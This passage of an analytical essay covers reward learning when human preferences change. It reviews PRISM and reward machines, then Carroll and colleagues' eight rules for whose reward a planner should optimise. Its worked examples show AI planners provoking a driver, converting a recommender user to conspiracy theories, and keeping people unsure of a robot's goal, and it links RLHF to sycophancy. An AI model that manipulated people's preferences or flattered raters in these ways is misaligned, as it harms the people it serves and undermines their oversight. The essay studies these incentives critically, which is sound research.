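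From 1,024 simulated trajectories, PRISM predicted the agent's actions better than any of the other models, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. In an example trajectory, its estimate of the current intention follows the rising counter and switches sharply after repeated barriers. Sheng and colleagues also say that PRISM recovered both intentions with the lowest error. Their own results contradict this for the "goal" intention:

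| Model | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

The error is the expected value difference, which measures how far the recovered values are from the true ones. A fixed reward did worst on "abandon" and best on "goal", perhaps because the agent spends most of its time pursuing it. PRISM's advantage over the Markov chain on "goal" is small compared with the variation between test runs.

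A model with no counter did almost as well in a world built around one because counting improves the average prediction only slightly. Even if an observer could see every change of intention, knowing the count would lower the log loss by only about 0.08 nats per barrier, and here the intentions are hidden. The average also obscures the difference that matters to a driver, between a 15% and a 75% chance that the next cut-in makes her lose her temper.

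The comparison also does not show whether the long memory helped. PRISM can use the fact that the agent has just hit a barrier and the Markov chain cannot, so a model that reacted to the latest barrier without counting earlier ones might have performed as well as PRISM. SWIRL's state-dependent transitions could have tested this if the barriers were part of the state, but Sheng and colleagues did not include SWIRL in this experiment.

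On the same 238 labyrinth recordings, PRISM's test log-likelihood was −0.65 per step and SWIRL's was −0.73, so PRISM typically gave the mouse's next move a probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for SWIRL. The comparison used a two-node window for SWIRL, although Ke and colleagues had already found that windows of three and four nodes predicted better.

A more worrying problem with this comparison is that the input to PRISM's network at each step includes the action that the model is then supposed to explain. Sheng and colleagues don't say how they computed the test score. If they used the network's output after it had read the action, the score makes the model look better than it is.

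The driver example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a network learns to output "rushed" whenever she overtakes and "calm" whenever she yields. It would give her actual choices probabilities of 0.74 and 0.61, for a log loss of about 0.38 nats. The correct model has to predict her choice beforehand, so its log loss can be no lower than 0.649 nats. The network would look far better even though it had learned nothing about what makes her rushed. Ke and colleagues score SWIRL with the forward algorithm, which predicts each action only from what came before, so SWIRL's score and the network's may not be comparable. Repeating the comparison with the network's input shifted by one step would settle this.

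The third test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. PRISM needs a finite list of states, so the researchers grouped the camera images into 2,048 clusters and the movements into 32. With four modes, it split the recordings into phases that the researchers could name as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. The fit kept improving up to six modes, the most they tried, but beyond four the segments became too short to interpret.

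The person's preference probably stays the same across these phases, because someone who wants a pot on the stove has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it there. The modes of a thirsty mouse are more like the driver's, because drinking plausibly changes what the mouse wants next.

### Fewer switches, or a machine with a memory

With enough modes and switches, a model can explain almost any behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each stretch for as long as an unchanging reward could explain it, then marking a switch and starting a new stretch. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest number of switches that could explain the behaviour, though the true number could be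 larger.

The algorithm needs a lot of data. In a simulated task with 50 time steps and five switches, it found all five switches from 8 million trajectories but only about one from 200,000. When data are scarce, it detects too few switches, which is the safer error if the main concern is inferring moods that don't exist.

For the driver, the bigger obstacle is that the method assumes every demonstration changes reward at the same step, such as the twelfth, whatever has happened by then. That suits a task with a timetable. The method has no transition function, so it could not predict how the next cut-in will change her preferences.

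A reward machine connects the past to the reward more directly. It has a small set of internal states and rules for moving between them when events occur. The reward depends on both the current state and the event. For example, a robot that delivers coffee earns a reward for reaching the office only if the machine is in its "has coffee" state.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a search method that infers such machines from behaviour alone. The search starts with a random machine, repeatedly changes some of its rules and rewards, and usually keeps the changes that make the expert's behaviour more probable. Early on, it also accepts many changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. In three small grid tasks, an agent trained on the inferred machine earned at least as much as the expert, who made occasional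 mistakes. This does not prove that the search found the right machine. The researchers also had to specify the number of internal states.

A four-state machine could represent a driver who loses her temper at the third cut-in and calms down one state at a time on smooth roads. Even with only two kinds of event and two possible reward values, there are about 17 million candidate four-state machines. The transitions are also deterministic, so she would lose her temper at exactly the third cut-in every time. Like the fixed reward with a longer input, a reward machine is one unchanging function of the whole history, so it would represent her as always having wanted to overtake after three cut-ins, without any change in her preferences.

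### From recorded behaviour to answers

None of these models was built to learn how a robot's behaviour affects a person who answers its questions, and several of their assumptions don't hold in that setting.

These transitions depend on the demonstrator's own history. The mouse's history consists of places it chose to go, but the driver's includes what her car and the other cars did to her. PRISM could in principle take the cars' behaviour as input, since its observations can be anything, but its experiments used only the demonstrator's states and actions.

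Sheng and colleagues also work from complete recordings, which they acknowledge rules out following someone's intentions in real time. They tried a variant with explicit transition probabilities, which would make this possible. It predicted about as well, but the rewards it recovered were harder to interpret.

The amount of data is probably the hardest difference to overcome. The labyrinth recordings contain 119,000 steps, and PRISM's network has around 50,000 parameters. A person in a study might answer 100 questions, and each answer provides at most one bit of information. A network could learn a general pattern from thousands of people, and the robot could then adjust a few parameters for each new user, but nobody has collected such data.

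A smaller extension of Basu and colleagues' model might be enough. The robot could keep a running total h of the features of past trajectories, in which older ones gradually fade, and use it in the mode-utility in place of the last trajectory:

hᵢ = ρ · hᵢ₋₁ + φ(ξᵢ₋₁)

P(next mode is m) ∝ exp(b_m + β_m·hᵢ)

The decay rate ρ lies between 0 and 1, and b_m sets how likely mode m is when nothing has happened. If ρ and every b_m are zero, the model is the same as the original with a uniform G. With five features and two modes, this model adds two parameters to the original 15, since only the difference between the two b's matters.

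For example, suppose the gap between the driver's rushed and calm scores starts at −3, each cut-in adds 1 to it, and ρ is 0.8. She is rushed with probability 0.12 after one cut-in, 0.36 after three, 0.59 after five and 0.81 after ten. One uneventful trajectory after the tenth cut-in lowers the probability only to 0.64. The total does not reset when she changes mode, so it would not exactly reproduce PRISM's frustration counter.

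Most of the existing method would still work. The robot knows which clips it has shown, so it can compute h for any candidate ρ, and the likelihood of each answer is still a weighted average of two softmax models. The same sampler could then maintain a belief over all 17 numbers, and the robot could use that belief to choose its questions by mutual information.

The demonstration, however, would no longer reset her mode. The robot would have to log everything she watched in the session, and it would still have no record of her drive to the laboratory. It would also need to show different numbers of cut-ins before similar pairs of options, because a single clip followed by two comparisons reveals little about how frustration builds up.

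In the example, she would choose to overtake 43% of the time after one cut-in and 60% after five. Detecting that difference would take about 140 answers in each case, and half of all the answers would require her to sit through five cut-ins first. Researchers could start by pooling answers from many people and fitting the model twice, once with ρ fixed at zero and once with ρ free. If the second version did not predict new answers better, one step of memory would be enough for the situations they tested.

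## What a robot should do when its behaviour changes the person's preferences

Once a car has learned what makes the driver rushed, its planning software can use this to avoid annoying her, or to annoy her on purpose if a rushed driver is easier to please. The reward dynamics only describe her, so they don't determine which the car should do. Basu and colleagues did not have to address this question, because they optimised each clip in their user study for a single reward function.

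When a driver's reward function changes during a drive, the planner needs a rule for adding up rewards over the whole drive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight such rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and find that each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

### The driver's changing reward as a planning problem

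Planning software often represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and one reward function. The software searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

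- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
- A, the robot's possible actions
- T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state
- R_θ(s, a, s'), the reward for a step as judged from cognitive state θ

The two-mode model is an instance of this. One step is one trajectory, the state is the traffic situation, and the action is how the car drives. Θ contains the calm and rushed modes, R_θ is w_m·φ(ξ), and the transition formula supplies the part of T that governs the mode. Carroll and colleagues assume that the robot already knows all of this, but Basu and colleagues' robot has to estimate it. The assumption helps Carroll and colleagues' argument because any remaining difficulty cannot be due to a lack of data.

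In this framework, any of the driver's reward functions can be applied to any step, including one she experiences in a different mode. For example, while calm, she can have a view about how the car should treat her when she is rushed. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

### A five-step drive

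Suppose that a drive has five steps, and that in each one the car can drive gently, drive fast, or provoke the driver by crawling along close behind a lorry. She starts calm. One provoking step makes her rushed for the rest of the drive, and nothing else changes her mode. The rewards are:

| Step | By the calm reward | By the rushed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | −1 | 2 |
| Provoking | 0 | 0 |

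The value of a plan depends on whose judgement counts:

| Plan | By her mode at each step | By her initial mode | By her final mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle for five steps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Provoke her, then drive fast for four steps | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| Drive fast for four steps, then provoke her | −4 | −4 | 8 |

If the car adds up the reward she has at each moment, provoking her scores 8, compared with 5 for not provoking her. Under her initial reward, the scores are −4 and 5. Provoking her also scores higher under her final reward, but so does the plan in the last row, which gets the same score and is much worse for her. In that plan, the car drives fast for four steps while she dislikes it, then provokes her at the end so that she approves in retrospect.

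Provocation can earn more than gentle driving here because it lowers the reward for only one step and raises it for every later step. Over H steps, scored by the mode she is in at each step, provocation earns 2(H − 1) and gentle driving earns H, so provocation earns more on any drive of three steps or more. If the provoking step earned −100 instead of 0, provocation would still earn more from 103 steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions and a change that is certain and irreversible. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a planner that scores each moment by the person's reward function at that moment and adds up the scores will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

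Real moods are less certain and don't last forever. In the running example, whether the car has an incentive to provoke the driver depends on the designer's choice of G. Suppose that the car always knows the driver's mode and can overtake, yield or crawl behind a lorry. Crawling has features (0.2, 2.0) and scores 1.44 less than yielding by the calm reward. Under a uniform G, the car never crawls, because the driver soon stops being rushed. But if G gives her a 0.8 chance of staying in her current mode, the car maximises her long-run reward by crawling whenever she is calm and overtaking whenever she is rushed. This policy gives an average reward of 0.38 per trajectory, compared with 0.34 if the car yields when she is calm. By the calm reward alone, the policy averages −1.06, while always yielding averages −0.30.

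Planning only one step ahead removes some of the robot's incentives to change the person's preferences, but not all of them. In the five-step drive, a car that plans this way drives gently, since gentle driving earns 1 immediately and provoking earns 0. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the reader trust the recommendations less later. A one-step planner chooses clickbait whenever the reader still trusts the recommendations, while a planner that looks further ahead takes the later loss of trust into account. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, though a longer horizon can also make other strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction.

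### Eight answers to the question of whose reward counts

The table lists the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare and shows how each applies to the five-step drive. Where a rule refers to what would happen if the robot did nothing, we treat gentle driving as doing nothing.

| Rule | What judges each step | Choice in the five-step drive |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her mode at that step | Provoke first |
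| Final reward | The mode she ends in | Provoke first or last |
| Initial reward | The mode she starts in | Gentle |
| Natural shifts reward | The modes she would probably have been in if the robot did nothing | Gentle |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her mode at that step, but the robot may not alter the chances of each mode | Gentle |
| Myopic reward | Her current mode, one step at a time | Gentle |
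| Privileged reward | One mode that the designer picks | Gentle for calm, fast throughout for rushed |
| ParetoUD | Every mode, each of which can veto a plan | Gentle |

Real-time reward is the most intuitively appealing rule. If the person in the car is now late for a train, it seems wrong to drive slowly because she was relaxed at breakfast. But the rule also lets the car influence which preferences she will have later. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. Maximising real-time reward means converting him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

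The argument for final reward is that people often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a good reason to trust a student's later opinion of a difficult course. The argument is weak if the robot produced the later opinion. Final reward also ignores everything the person thought earlier.

Initial reward seems to remove the robot's incentive to make her easier to please, but it also ignores her if she changes her mind for good reasons. Suppose she is rushed when the drive starts and calms down by herself after the first step. The car would keep driving fast, even though each fast step would then be worth 2 − 4 = −2 by her own judgement. Carroll and colleagues call a related effect "reward lock-in", in which the robot holds someone to the preferences it first learned.

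Optimizing for a person's initial reward can even lead them away from the preferences it reflects. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although writing poetry would make him miserable. An assistant that optimizes for his initial reward motivates him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it, even though each step is then worth −10 to him.

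A cooking game shows how both rules could lead a robot to get in someone's way. Apart from the score, a player at first cares only about delivering finished soups, but they come to enjoy whatever task they do. Each soup needs three onions, so a player who likes delivering onions has more to enjoy than one who likes delivering soups. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions instead. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions in case the player starts to like delivering them. Carroll and colleagues worked out these incentives by reasoning about the game and did not test them on players.

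Natural shifts reward is a compromise that scores behaviour by the preferences the person would have developed without the robot. If ordinary traffic would leave the driver rushed 30% of the time, gentle driving scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and fast driving scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1. Because these weights don't depend on the driver's actual mode, provoking her would not raise the car's score, but the car would also drive gently when she really is in a hurry.

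A privileged reward works well if everyone agrees which mode has the better judgement. Most people would probably choose calm for a driver, but someone hurrying to a hospital has good reason to be rushed. Philosophers have proposed relying on what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a real person in that state and ask her.

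ParetoUD is their own proposal. Its first requirement is that the robot's policy π must be "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward judged from cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the robot must choose one that no other passing policy improves on under one reward function without doing worse under another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, or at least not mind.

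What ParetoUD allows depends heavily on the meaning of "nothing". If it means gentle driving, no other plan passes, because gentle driving already earns 5, the maximum under the calm reward. If it means handing over the controls, which is worth 0 in both modes, the car could drive gently throughout or replace one or two of the gentle steps with fast ones. These three plans are worth 5, 3 and 1 by the calm reward and 0, 2 and 4 by the rushed one, and ParetoUD does not rank them. It also rules out any plan that is worse than "nothing" by the rushed reward, even though she would enter the rushed mode only if the car provoked her. In four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, ParetoUD recommends inaction.

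### When the robot cannot stay neutral

In the two-mode model, a robot can hardly avoid influencing people, because every trajectory the car can take affects the driver's next mode. The designer therefore has to choose some way of driving as the baseline.

Constrained real-time reward would then have strange results. If the baseline is to yield every time and G is uniform, the car must keep her chance of being rushed at 0.50. It could tailgate at speed, with features (2.5, 2.5), because the calming effect of speed and the irritating effect of closeness cancel out, but it could not give her repeated smooth stretches, because they would make her calmer.

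People also pay for some kinds of influence. Students want teachers to change how they think, and patients want the same from therapists. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa and does not want her digital trainer to nudge her. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate to condemn it, although they would object to what the recommender did to Bob.

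The two examples have the same mathematical structure, with the same rewards, actions and transitions. Any rule based only on these must treat Diana and Bob alike. I think this is the most persuasive argument in the paper, because it also applies to rules nobody has thought of yet. A designer could avoid this problem by adding information that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the influence relies on deception, but would then have to decide which distinctions matter.

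### Would one reward that includes her mood settle it?

An earlier objection to modes was that the driver might have one fixed reward function that takes recent events as an input. Here, that would mean making her mode part of the state and letting a single reward function depend on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either implicitly chooses real-time reward or leaves the choice open. They also prove that once a designer has chosen a rule, an ordinary Markov decision process can express it, provided its states include the whole history. A designer can therefore always describe the problem with a fixed reward, but only after deciding whose judgement counts.

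Her answers to questions can't settle that decision either, because they show only how much she prefers one option to another within a mode, not whether she is better off calm or rushed. Adding 1 to the calm reward of every step would change none of her choices. But gentle driving would then earn 10 by real-time reward and provoking her 1 + 8 = 9, so the car would leave her calm. In the running example with lasting moods, adding 0.13 to the calm reward is enough to stop the car from crawling behind lorries.

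Only two of the eight rules, real-time reward and final reward, are sensitive to this. The others either judge all plans by the same reward functions with the same weights, or compare options only within her current mode. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists disagree about whether a person's rewards at different times can be compared. Asking her for absolute scores might not help, since she could exaggerate in either mode to get her way.

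### What common training methods reward

Few designers deliberately choose one of these rules. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training methods implicitly apply one, and that which one depends on when they collect feedback.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded for clicks as they happen. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so the total is close to real-time reward, and the recommender can raise it by changing users into people who click more. Other systems first learn a reward model and then optimise it, which can amount to optimising initial reward. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward model while a patient endorsed unhealthy thought patterns might keep encouraging those patterns, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

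Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's comparisons of finished responses. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because the annotator judges a response after reading it, when it may already have affected her judgement. Flattery or a falsely authoritative tone can then raise the rating. Their account fits the sycophancy that other researchers have documented in language models, but it doesn't show that changed preferences caused the sycophancy, because an annotator who has always liked flattery would give the same ratings.

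Methods in this field can be classified the same way. A robot optimizes initial reward if it learns one set of weights w on a calm morning and keeps planning with it. It optimizes real-time reward if it learns the weights for both modes, tracks the driver's mode, and plans several trajectories ahead for whichever reward she will have at the time. A more accurate model of her preferences can therefore give the robot a reason to manipulate her that it would not have with a cruder model.

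### Robots that plan to change people

Roboticists have already built planners that use predictions of how people change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model a person whose "internal model" changes continuously during a task. The internal model can be an estimate of how the robot moves, a goal or a set of preferences. A neural network learns from recordings how each new observation changes the internal model. The planner includes the internal model in its state, much as a car's planner could include the driver's mode.

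In the simulations of teaching, the person had a wrong idea of the robot's physics. The robot lost reward for the remaining error and for departing from the person's commands. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the person's understanding was good enough. In the fourth, the learner ignored small errors, so the robot kept trying to correct them.

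In other simulations, the robot changed what the person was trying to do. In one, she wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has enough room. In another, she reaches straight for a cup, although approaching from above is more likely to succeed. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot has a privileged reward, meaning that it knows best. This is reasonable for a full tray, because she would presumably agree if she looked. They acknowledge that her reward could also be described as fixed, with only her subgoals changing. Neither description would justify letting a robot decide how much a driver should value speed.

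A further experiment tested teaching on real people. Recordings of 12 people provided the training data, and 10 others steered a robot arm around four targets using hand gestures. The arm had an artificial bias in one direction, which the teaching robot exaggerated at first to make it easier to notice. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching than without it (p = 0.001). This shows that a planner can use a learned model of change to help people. However, the participants were learning a fact about the arm, so the robot had a correct answer to teach.

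In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence as a robot changing a person's behaviour in a way that increases the robot's own reward. They first tested a car designed to slow down a human driver, on the assumption that people would always respond to it in the same way. Participants earned points for making progress. Over 36 interactions, 45 people online became less likely to yield to the car, and ten people in a driving simulator learned to get further despite it.

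This is a reason for caution about the two-mode model, in which β never changes. Sagheb and colleagues make a similar criticism of Carroll and colleagues' formalism, saying that it ignores long-term changes in how people respond. A designer could address this criticism by making the state include the person's current way of responding.

Their own framework does something like this. It has one hidden variable for the person's current strategy, such as defensive driving, and another for the rules she follows in changing it. The robot updates its beliefs about both and uses those beliefs to plan. In a simulator study, 20 people each completed 180 trials, 60 with each of three controllers. The new controller held drivers back more than either alternative, both on a highway and at an intersection. Participants also found it harder to predict and felt that they changed their driving more because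 of it. The reported p-values are mostly below 0.001, but the tests appear to treat 600 trials from 20 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

In a second study, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. A simplified version of the framework rewarded the drone for keeping people unsure of its goal, so the drone switched unpredictably between crossing aggressively and crossing cautiously. It spent significantly less time backing away from people than a more predictable drone did.

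None of the eight rules describes these robots, because their objective ignores the person's reward. The car lost reward for the participant's speed and for collisions, and the collision penalty was its only safeguard. An objective like this could sometimes be justified, for example to slow down a speeding driver and protect other people. But a robot that keeps its influence by being hard to predict also makes it harder for people to object or get out of its way. Tian and colleagues' penalty for overriding the person is a better safeguard, though it limits how much the robot intervenes and not how it changes the person.

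### A workable rule for the car

A designer could have the car respond to the driver's mode without giving it a reason to change that mode. The car would use its estimate of her current mode to decide how to drive now. When planning further ahead, it would predict her later modes as if it were going to drive in an agreed, ordinary way, whatever it actually plans to do. It could still hurry when she is in a hurry, but it would gain nothing by making her feel rushed. In the five-step drive it would drive gently, and in the running example it would yield when she is calm and overtake when she is rushed.

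Under this rule, the car gets no credit for calming her down, though she might want that. Carroll and colleagues point out that their reward functions cannot directly express a preference about changing from one reward function to another. The car could ask her, once when she seems calm and again when she seems rushed, whether she would like it to take a slower road if that would leave her calmer. If she says yes both times, the car has good reason to influence her. If her answers differ, it should keep to ordinary driving and let her choose the road.
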